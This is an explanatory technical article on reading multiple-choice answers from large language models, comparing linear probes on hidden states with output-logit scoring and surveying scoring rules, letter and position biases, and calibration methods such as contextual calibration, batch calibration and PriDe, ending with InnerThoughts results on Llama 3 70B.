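# Probing hidden states versus reading output logits for multiple-choice answers in large language models

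## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. At each position, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. To get an answer to a multiple-choice question, researchers usually show the model the question with its lettered options, compare the scores of A, B, C and D, and treat the letter with the highest score as the model's answer. While computing these scores, the model also produces long vectors of numbers called hidden states. Anyone with access to them can train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the correct option. In many experiments, the probe gets more questions right than the model's own output does. This may be because the hidden states contain answers that never reach the output, or because the experimenters used a poor method to read the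 output.

Which explanation is right matters for interpreting benchmark results, because a bad reading of the output understates what a model can do. It also matters for error detection, because a hidden state that separates right answers from wrong ones better than the output does could flag mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Some researchers also conclude more broadly that models have knowledge that their outputs don't reflect. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) concludes that many failures "stem not from missing knowledge, but from how the knowledge is utilized". *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the internal representation carries more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. Both conclusions rely on a hidden-state score being higher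 than an output score, so they are only as reliable as that comparison.

Much of the evidence comes from the same few benchmarks. MMLU has four-option questions on subjects in the sciences, humanities and social sciences. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions that simple search methods get wrong. TruthfulQA asks about topics that many people have false beliefs about. The models studied have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and answer without first writing out any reasoning. Nearly all are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their hidden states.

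### From the prompt to four scores

*InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical question from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It asks which of four statements about childhood brain tumours is true. The correct option is B, that most of them lie below the tentorium, a membrane above the cerebellum. The prompt consists of the word "Question:", the question, the four options with their letters, and "Answer:". The model is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

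The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. In Llama 3 70B these vectors have 8,192 entries. They then pass through 80 layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe what happens in each layer. An attention step gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately, and both steps add their result to the vector that was already there:

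hidden state after layer l = hidden state after layer l − 1 + attention output + feedforward output

Each token's residual stream is a running sum that every layer adds to, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. Only attention moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The colon after "Answer" is the last token in the prompt, so its hidden state can draw on the question and all four options. In the early layers, this hidden state mostly represents the colon itself. Jurafsky and Martin explain that by the top layers it usually represents the token that should come next.

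Only the last layer's hidden state at that final token goes on to the output. The model first normalises it, which keeps its size within a fixed range. Llama models use a method called RMSNorm: they divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned gain. Call the result n. The model then multiplies n by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 8,192 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With u(B) for the row that belongs to the token B, the score of B is

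z(B) = u(B) · n

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This score is the logit of B. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 17, 18, 16 and 15. Softmax over these four gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03, so the answer is B, which has the highest probability.

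Direct querying selects the answer letter with the highest logit of the four, with no correction and no training. It ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it returns a letter even when the model's most likely next token is a word such as "The". Comparing letters is called lettered scoring, while cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the options' full texts.

### What a linear probe does

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the method on image-recognition networks. They compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places in a network without disturbing it. A probe takes a hidden state h from a chosen layer and computes

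p = softmax(W h + b)

For a four-option question on Llama 3 70B, W is a table of 4 by 8,192 numbers and b holds four more, which makes 32,772 numbers to learn. The language model's own weights stay as they are. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average over N labelled questions of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct option:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct option)

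A question on which the correct option gets 0.64 adds about 0.45 to the sum, and one on which it gets 0.03 adds about 3.5, so confident mistakes add the most. Because the problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. But a probe with 32,772 adjustable numbers can overfit a few hundred questions by memorizing their labels, so many researchers penalize large weights. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, the loss includes the squared length of the weight vector times a constant, and the researchers tune that constant on separate data.

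Researchers therefore usually divide the questions into three groups. They use the training questions to fit W and b, the validation questions to choose everything else, such as the layer, the strength of the penalty and when to stop training, and the test questions to compute the final score. For MMLU, Chételat and colleagues had 99,842 training, 1,531 validation and 14,042 test questions. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of language models for DNA, states explicitly that the test set is never used to choose what to read.

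Choosing the probe's layer by its score on the test questions inflates the probe's measured accuracy. Suppose that probes at all 80 layers have a true accuracy of 60%, and that the test has 500 questions. Each measured score would typically differ from 60% by about two points by chance, and if the 80 scores varied independently, the highest would be near 65%. The real inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. The model's output has only one score, so this selection doesn't inflate its accuracy.

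A high probe score at some layer means that the answer is easy to read off there, but not necessarily that earlier layers held less information about it. Each layer of an image network computes its result from the layer before, so no layer can add information about the picture. Yet when Alain and Bengio put probes along ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The later layers had rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. The same applies to a language model, because a good enough reader could work out its answer to a question from the prompt alone.

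### The output is already a linear classifier

Stack the unembedding rows for A, B, C and D into a table U with four rows. The four logits are then

z = U n

This is the probe's formula with U in place of W, the normalised last hidden state in place of h, and b set to zero. Direct querying is therefore also a linear classifier on a hidden state. Unlike the probe's weights, its weights come from the language model's training, in which the row for B was fitted to the letter's use in blood types, school grades and people's initials as well as exam answers.

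RMSNorm divides the hidden state by a single positive number, which scales all four answer logits equally. This changes the gaps between them, and so how confident the model looks, but not their order. Once the learned gains are absorbed into the unembedding matrix U, the model chooses the same letter as a linear classifier that applies U to the raw hidden state.

The identity also shows that the choice of letter depends on very little of the hidden state. B's logit is higher than A's when (u(B) − u(A)) · n is above zero. Four letters give three independent differences of this kind, so three numbers computed from an 8,192-entry vector determine the choice. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models encode about the spelling of words, describes this using the span of the answer tokens' rows, which is the set of all sums of scaled copies of those rows. At the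 last layer, any part of the hidden state outside the span has no effect on the choice between the answers.

The correct answer can be readable from a model's hidden state even when another token gets a higher logit. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) calls this a negative margin. A token's logit is the length of its row in the unembedding matrix multiplied by the hidden state's component along that row. The row's length is fixed for each token, so that part of the logit does not depend on the question.

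### Why a probe can score higher

A probe can differ from this built-in classifier by using other directions in the hidden state, reading another layer or token, or learning from labelled questions. Any of these differences can raise the probe's score, and most experiments change more than one at once.

We start with the directions, keeping the probe on the last hidden state. Suppose the model has a preference for A that adds 1.5 to A's logit on every question. The logits from the example become 18.5, 18, 16 and 15, and the answer changes from B to A. A probe corrects this by learning a value of b that subtracts 1.5 from A's score. The probe's accuracy improves, but the four logits already contained the information, and subtracting 1.5 from A's logit would have made the same correction. Chételat and colleagues describe Linear Probe Calibration, which tests for this by fitting a linear classifier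 to the four logits alone. If that classifier does as well as a probe on the full hidden state, the output wasn't missing any information.

If right and wrong answers separate along a direction outside the span of the letters' rows, the hidden state contains information that no reweighting of the four logits can recover. *Character Information in Language Models* tests for this by projecting the last hidden state onto the span and measuring how much accuracy a probe loses. The span was informative, but not much more so than a set of directions chosen without labels. Models with further training after pretraining lost 0.032 less accuracy than base models, which would fit the idea that such training moves the answer into the part of the state that determines the letter logits. The evidence for this idea is weak because all the models with further training came from two families, Qwen3 and Phi-4,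 and the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) changes only the unembedding directions, by multiplying the normalised last hidden state from one point in a model's training by the unembedding matrix from another. Any change in the answer then comes from the matrix. A separate linear probe measures how much information about the answer can be read from the same states.

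A gap between the probe and the output is harder to interpret when the probe reads an earlier layer. If a probe at layer 50 beats the output, the later layers may have lost the answer, or they may have kept it in a form that the output matrix's rows for the answer letters miss. Probing the last layer as well can distinguish these cases. Reading from a different token can also change the input. Armstrong and colleagues append each candidate answer to the question in turn and read the hidden state at the end of it, so the model processes only one candidate at a time. Comparing that probe with letter logits from a prompt that lists all the options would change both the prompt and the readout method. They use a fair baseline that scores the same candidates in the same format.

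Training a probe on labelled questions can raise its score without drawing on the model's knowledge. When Alain and Bengio trained probes on the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2%. If longer options tend to be right in a multiple-choice benchmark, a probe can also learn this from the labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which the same probe is trained on random labels to see how far its accuracy drops. Linear probes tend to pass, but more flexible ones often score well on random labels too, by memorising them. Belinkov notes that the check suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences, so it applies only loosely to exam questions.

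The comparison also favours the probe because of the labels. In *Character Information in Language Models*, the probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model sees three in its prompt. The researchers add that small models handle the answer format less well, which could explain part of the gap between their probe and output accuracy. In the largest models, the probe is right 99 to 100% of the time, and the output is about as accurate.

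Even if a probe beats the output logits in a fair comparison, the model may not use the information the probe found. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the point for current language models, explaining that probing measures whether information is available and that testing its causal role requires other experiments.

### AUROC and the two meanings of calibration

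Accuracy is the natural measure for picking one option out of four. For error detection, which means judging single answers as right or wrong, many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct item scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The exceptions are the pairs that match 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

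Imbalanced classes do not distort AUROC the way they distort accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether transplanting a hidden state into another run of the model will correct that run's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this works for 17% of the states on average, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

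AUROC also does not depend on the cutoff between "right" and "wrong". Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, and a model whose scores all fall on the "right" side of the cutoff can still rank the answers perfectly. A model's AUROC and accuracy can therefore seem to contradict each other when both are correct. Armstrong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.693 for their hidden-state method on single answers, against 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. Both are rather weak detectors, but the hidden states are clearly better, putting about 69 out of 100 pairs in the right order compared with about 58 for the output.

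"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, as Chételat and colleagues point out. A model is statistically calibrated if its probabilities match its results, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Bias calibration means correcting the scores for a preference unrelated to the question, like the 1.5 extra points for A. Halving all four logits makes the probabilities less extreme, which may improve statistical calibration, but it doesn't change any answers, whereas subtracting 1.5 from the logit of A does.

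## Reading the answer from the output and correcting its biases

A model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark can depend heavily on whether researchers use lettered or cloze scoring. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options with letters, so one run scores them all. To do well, the model has to find the right option and match it to its letter. Cloze scoring avoids the letters but takes more runs.

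### Lettered and cloze scoring

For cloze scoring, the software appends the text of one option to the question and runs the model. For each token of the option, it reads off the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the question and the option's earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole option. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

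log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token j | question, tokens 1 to j − 1)

The software repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest total. The options never appear together in the model's input, so their order can't affect the result. But an option such as "all of the above" makes no sense on its own.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a cup, a puddle, a coffee cup and a whirlpool bath. With made-up numbers, three ways of scoring them can lead to three different answers:

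| Option | Tokens | Log probability after the question | Same, per token | Log probability after a neutral phrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | −4 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| Puddle | 1 | −6 | −6 | −9 | 3 |
| Coffee cup | 2 | −5 | −2.5 | −7 | 2 |
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | −9 | −3 | −16 | 7 |

The raw log probability favours "Cup". Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so this score favours short options made of common words. "Whirlpool bath" also loses probability to wordings that aren't on the list. A model may give probability to other correct answers, such as "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition.

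Length normalisation divides an option's log probability by its number of tokens. In the example it favours "Coffee cup", because "cup" is easy to predict after "Coffee" and so raises the average. The method therefore favours options whose later words are easy to predict from their earlier ones.

The last column divides the option's probability by its unconditional probability, which is a subtraction in logarithms. Holtzman and colleagues estimate the unconditional probability by putting the option after a short phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:", without the question. "Whirlpool bath" is rare after that phrase, but the question makes it much more likely, so it gets the highest score. Options score higher the more the question raises their probability, however unusual their wording.

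None of the three rules is best on every benchmark. Holtzman and colleagues tested them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy was 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with division by the unconditional probability. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, the same three rules gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. Changing only the scoring rule therefore changed accuracy by more than 20 points on both benchmarks.

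To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues took COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, and scored the text of the question with each option placed before it, instead of scoring the options. The scored text was then the same for every option, so different wordings could no longer compete for probability, and all the scoring rules did well.

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) scored the same questions with both methods. They tested eight models trained to follow instructions, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They were studying quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, so they ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

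Several of these small models answered the lettered questions by position. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, and the released version always lists the correct answer first. With lettered scoring, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse order, so it almost always chose the first option. Its cloze score was 47.6%, close to guessing. TinyLlama-1.1B preferred the second option and scored 18.8% and 80.2% in the same two orders. On average across models and datasets, the 16-bit models kept their answer in only 45% of cases when the order was reversed.

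But on ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, four of the eight models scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring, while three fell to chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different mixtures of knowledge and position preference.

The measured effect of quantization also depended on the scoring method. When SmolLM2-1.7B went from 16 to 4 bits, its HaluEval accuracy rose by 9.8 points under length-normalised cloze scoring and by an insignificant 0.8 points under raw cloze scoring. Under lettered scoring it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over both orders. Across 64 such changes, the cloze and lettered results had a correlation of 0.10. Some of the disagreement comes from noise, so Abbas and colleagues measured how consistent each method's results were across random halves of the questions. Consistency was 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for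 lettered scoring, which limits the possible correlation between them to about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77.

Noise therefore explains little of the disagreement. Position preference doesn't explain all of it either, because the correlation was still only 0.13 after Abbas and colleagues rotated the options through every position and averaged. For small models, they recommend cloze scoring with more than one kind of normalisation. They didn't test any model above 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may handle letters better.

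### When the model would write something else

The letter with the highest logit is not always the answer the model goes on to write. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the model is asked to complete "A desert environment is". Its reply starts with the same words, describes the low rainfall and settles on option C, but scoring by the highest letter logit records A. One likely reason is that "A" is also an English article, so its logit is high when the model is about to start a sentence with it.

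The letter and the reply can also differ because each new token can draw on the reply so far, which doesn't exist yet when the software reads the first token. Sometimes a reply contradicts itself, for example by giving the letter C with the text of option B.

Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and note which option each reply chose. They compared these judgements with the first-token letters using Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 74.7 when the prompt gave no instructions about format and 94.1 when it asked for a fixed answer format.

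Average accuracy hides most of this mismatch. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, the eight models averaged 58.3% when scored by first-token letter without format instructions, and 59.7% when a separate language model extracted the answers from their replies. But the two methods often disagree on individual questions. This is a problem for error detection, because a probe that predicts a model's mistakes requires accurate labels for which answers were wrong.

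Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more serious failure in prompts that contain one question inside another. They examined lm-polygraph, a library that estimates how confident a model is in its answers. One of its methods, P(True), shows the model a question and the answer it gave earlier, then asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The library uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. But when the inner question comes from MMLU, it includes its own instruction to reply with a letter.

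Guo and colleagues ran this on 500 MMLU questions with three Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The most probable next token was an answer letter on 387, 496 and 500 of the questions, respectively. On 179, 215 and 129 of them it was C or D, which the true-or-false question doesn't offer, so the models were often about to answer the MMLU question again. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each model.

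As a result, P(True) couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC over the three models was 0.503, the same as guessing. Guo and colleagues then tried other ways to read the output:

| What they read | Average AUROC on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.503 |
| "True" compared with "False" at the same position | 0.660 |
| The labels (A) and (B) at the same position | 0.563 |
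| A compared with B, after starting the reply with "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 |
| Probability of "True", without the inner instruction to reply with a letter | 0.587 |

Comparing "True" with "False" helps because it isolates the share of their combined probability that goes to "True". The probability of "True" alone is that share multiplied by the combined probability. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the share had an AUROC of 0.674, but the combined probability had an AUROC of 0.353, meaning that it tended to be higher for wrong answers. Multiplying the two lowered the AUROC to 0.423. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would look far better than the library's score on these questions, but no better than the comparison of "True" with "False".

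No fix always works. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the library's original score had a higher AUROC (0.659) than comparing "True" with "False" (0.618). Guo and colleagues also tested a task in which a model predicts whether a reader will answer a question correctly. On that task, comparing only the permitted answers left the three Qwen3 models at 0.493, and starting the reply with a suitable phrase raised the figure to 0.615.

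Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens and checking which token is most probable overall. If the permitted answers hold less than half the probability on a typical question, the model is probably about to write something else. Researchers should also check that the answers begin with different tokens, since some tokenizers start all of them with the same space token. A high total doesn't prove that the score is good, so researchers also need to test the score against the answers it is meant to predict.

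### Preferences for letters and positions

Even when the model is about to write a letter, it may favour some letters over others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, including the first two generations of Llama. On 1,000 MMLU questions with equal numbers of correct As, Bs, Cs and Ds, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1%, but rose to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

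A model that chooses A too often may be biased toward the letter or toward whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in another test removed them. They computed accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that the bias in most models comes mainly from favoring certain letters.

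An option's position also matters, but less consistently. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the bias on MMLU and ARC-Challenge grew slightly without the letters, which suggests that the preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters is also a poor remedy because, for the open-weight models, it replaces lettered scoring with cloze scoring and usually lowers accuracy.

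Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured models' preferences among answer letters without giving them any questions. (They call their method cloze testing, although it compares letters.) Their prompt asked for the best answer, but each option contained only the word "choice". When they averaged over all 24 orders of the letters, every model they tested preferred A.

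They then made versions of MMLU in which one letter is never correct. Mistral scored 27.3% when A was never correct and between 44.5% and 51.2% on the other versions. Llama 3 varied much less, scoring 56.0% when A was never correct and between 57.1% and 62.9% on the others. GPT-2, which chose A almost every time, scored 0.7% when A was never correct and about 33% on the others.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

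If a model prefers A even when there is no question, the blank prompt shows how much to subtract. This is the idea behind contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They replace the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and record the model's probabilities p₀. They then divide the probability of each answer i by its probability on the blank input:

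corrected p(i) ∝ p(i) / p₀(i)

Dividing probabilities has the same effect as subtracting logits, because softmax only adds the same constant to all the logarithms. Take the logits from the earlier example in which an extra 1.5 points for A changed the answer from B to A. Suppose the same prompt, with "N/A" in place of the question and the options, also favours A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
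| Logit with the question | 18.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 |
| Logit with the blank question | 11.5 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Difference | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Probability before correction | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability after correction | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B without requiring anyone to know the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three blank inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. With one prompt for judging whether reviews were positive, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was just "N/A". Correcting such preferences raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on their tasks.

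The blank input has to go into exactly the same prompt as the real questions. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours answers that appear often in the prompt's examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training text. Changing the examples or their order therefore changes the bias. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) accounts for this by running a separate blank prompt for each order of the answers.

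But a blank input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points to tasks where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model has good reason to lean towards "yes". On one such task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with text that looks more like the real inputs. As *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) describes it, the software draws random words from the unlabelled test texts until it has a string of average length. It repeats this M times and averages the model's probabilities:

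p₀(i) = (1/M) Σ p(i | random text m)

Random words also failed on the task where "N/A" failed, giving an accuracy of 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental connections between the random words and the examples in the prompt.

They avoid artificial inputs by averaging over the real ones. In batch calibration, the bias of each answer is its average score over a batch of M test questions. In terms of logits:

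corrected z(i) = z(i) − (1/M) Σ z(i | question m)

On the same task, accuracy was 82.5%, slightly above the uncorrected figure. Over 13 text classification tasks with PaLM 2-S, average accuracy was 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. About ten unlabelled examples were enough for a good estimate. *RBCorr* (2026), which proposes another correction of this kind, leaves domain-context calibration out of its comparison because batch calibration did better in these tests.

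Batch calibration assumes that correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the options. If B is correct on 90 of 100 questions, a good model will give B a high average score, and subtracting that average removes knowledge along with bias. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) warns that the correction lowers accuracy when the answers are very uneven. Its own system divides by the estimated bias raised to the power of 0.75, which removes only part of that bias. Moore and colleagues report that MMLU's answers are fairly even, from 23% A to 27% D on average across subjects. But the single-answer version of TruthfulQA lists the correct answer first on every question, so researchers would have to shuffle its options before using batch calibration.

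### Finding the letter preference by moving the options

Zheng and colleagues estimate the letter preference by showing the model the same question with its options in different orders. Suppose there are two options, and the logit of A is 1 point above the logit of B in the first order and 2 points above it after the options trade places. The model answers A both times. If each difference is the sum of a preference for the letter A and a preference for the content next to it, swapping the options reverses the sign of the content preference, so the letter preference is the average of the two differences, 1.5. The content next to A in the first order then contributes −0.5, so the model slightly prefers the other option.

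With n options, their method, PriDe, rotates the list so that each option appears once next to each letter. For every letter i, it averages the logarithm of the letter's probability over the n orders:

prior(i) = softmax( (1/n) Σ log p(i | order k) )

Each letter has been paired with every option once, so the content adds the same amount to each letter's average and cancels out. This leaves the model's prior, which combines its preferences for the letter and for its position because this method doesn't separate them. To save computing time, PriDe estimates the prior only on a small sample of the test questions, for example 5%. It averages these priors and divides the letter probabilities on all other questions by that average.

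This works if the model's scores for the content of the options don't depend on their order, and if its letter preference is similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that priors from one subject area usually worked on others, although accuracy could drop slightly when the areas were very different. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, often to the model's second choice, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

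A model that is sensitive to the order of the options may change its answer when they are reordered, and its answers overall may lean towards one position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures these effects separately for PriDe and batch calibration. It estimates the corrections on 5% of the questions and tests them on the other 95%, so no question is used to correct its own answer. Hanna and Feng, in a 2026 study cited by Abbas and colleagues, found that accuracy and sensitivity to order did not change together under such corrections, so steadier answers aren't necessarily better.

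The corrections can also perform poorly when answers are longer than one token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares them on Llama 3.1 8B in text classification, where the model scores the category names. Domain-context and batch calibration generally beat contextual calibration when the length of the names had little effect. Both performed poorly when length had a large effect, and a version of contextual calibration that also normalised for length did best. Lettered scoring avoids this problem because every answer is a single token.

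### Corrections that learn from labelled questions

Contextual, domain-context and batch calibration subtract the same few numbers from the scores on every question, as does PriDe once it has estimated its prior. With only two possible answers, this is equivalent to moving a single threshold, as *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows for several of these methods. Researchers with labelled questions can fit a more flexible correction.

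Zhou and colleagues also multiply the batch average by a single number, γ, before subtracting it, and choose the γ that gives the highest accuracy on labelled examples. With γ = 0 there is no correction, and γ = 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. Fitting γ raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S over the 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%, so most of the improvement from calibration had come without labels.

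Linear Probe Calibration, mentioned earlier, goes further. In *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024), it works on the model's output probabilities:

corrected p = softmax(A p + b)

The method is an ordinary logistic regression on the logits and, despite its name, uses no hidden states. For a four-option question, A and b have only 20 parameters in total, compared with 32,772 for the probe on Llama 3 70B. Because A can mix the scores, it can also correct errors that a fixed subtraction would miss, such as a tendency to choose C when the scores for B and C are both high. The method learns from labels, as a probe does, so it is a fairer comparison for a probe than direct querying is.

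| Method | Where the bias estimate comes from | Extra runs of the model | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Blank inputs | One per blank input | No |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the test texts | About 20 | No |
| Batch calibration | Average over the test questions | None | No |
| PriDe | Rotated options on a sample of questions | Three per sampled four-option question | No |
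| Batch calibration with fitted γ | Average over the test questions | One per labelled question | Yes |
| Linear probe calibration | Labelled questions | One per labelled question | Yes |

All of these methods need a fixed list of possible answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, so none of them can correct a freely written reply. They also use only the scores of the listed answers, so if the model was about to write something else, a correction may just rebalance scores that have little to do with its answer.

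## Training a predictor on every layer of Llama 3 70B

Correcting the letter scores cannot add any information about the right answer that they lack, so Chételat and colleagues bypass them in their method, InnerThoughts. They leave Llama 3 70B unchanged, run it once on each question and train a small neural network to pick the option from the hidden states of all 80 layers. They also train simpler predictors on the letter logits and on the last hidden state, using the same labelled questions. Comparing these predictors helps to separate the effect of training on labels from the effect of using the hidden states.

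### The questions and the network

The prompts have the format shown earlier for the question about brain tumours, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning. If a question refers to a passage, the passage comes first, after the word "Passage:". Six benchmarks supply the questions:

| Benchmark | Subject | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 68,226 | 14,620 | 14,621 |
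| CosmosQA | Everyday situations described in a passage | 20,209 | 5,053 | 2,985 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 99,842 | 1,531 | 14,042 |
| MedMCQA | Medical exams | 127,975 | 27,423 | 27,424 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 12,567 | 1,569 | 1,572 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage | 31,924 | 7,981 | 10,042 |

AQuA questions have five options and the others have four. In one AQuA question, two people run in opposite directions around a 380-metre track at 24 and 28 kilometres per hour, and the model has to choose when they will first meet. The correct option is 26 seconds. The model has to give the letter straight after "Answer:", without writing out the calculation.

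The network receives 80 hidden states of 8,192 entries each, all from the last token of the prompt. It shrinks this table in two steps before it scores the options. Leaving out the normalisation before each step, it computes

a(l) = ReLU(W₁ h(l) + b₁), for each layer l from 1 to 80

c(k) = ReLU(Σ W₂(k, l) a(l) + b₂(k)), summed over the layers, for k from 1 to 8

p = softmax(W₃ c + b₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step uses the same weights W₁ to turn each layer's hidden state into 32 numbers. The second combines the 80 layers into eight weighted mixtures, which leaves 8 × 32 = 256 numbers. The last step is a linear classifier on these numbers. For four options, the network has about 264,000 weights, not counting those in the normalisation. A linear probe on all 80 hidden states at once would have 2.6 million.

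With the right settings, a network of this design can reproduce the model's own answer. In the version Chételat and colleagues describe, the first step copies the hidden states unchanged, the second selects the last layer, and the third applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix. The network they trained can't do exactly this, because it keeps only 32 numbers per layer. But the model's choice of letter depends on only a few directions in the last hidden state, so 32 numbers should be enough to come close if training finds those directions.

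### The same labels with different inputs

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each method answered correctly:

| Method | AQuA | CosmosQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | LogiQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct querying | 36.5 | 78.4 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 82.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 35.9 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 83.3 | 63.7 | 80.5 |
| Logistic regression on the letter logits | 36.9 | 79.7 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 64.5 | 83.6 |
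| Neural network on the letter logits | 37.1 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 83.1 |
| Logistic regression on the last hidden state | 44.1 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 81.5 | 60.8 | 81.5 |
| Neural network on the last hidden state | 43.5 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 83.9 | 65.0 | 85.1 |
| Logistic regression on the last ten | 38.5 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 84.1 |
| Neural network on the last ten | 45.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 64.0 | 84.9 |
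| InnerThoughts (all 80 layers) | 47.2 | 80.3 | 74.1 | 84.0 | 66.6 | 87.2 |
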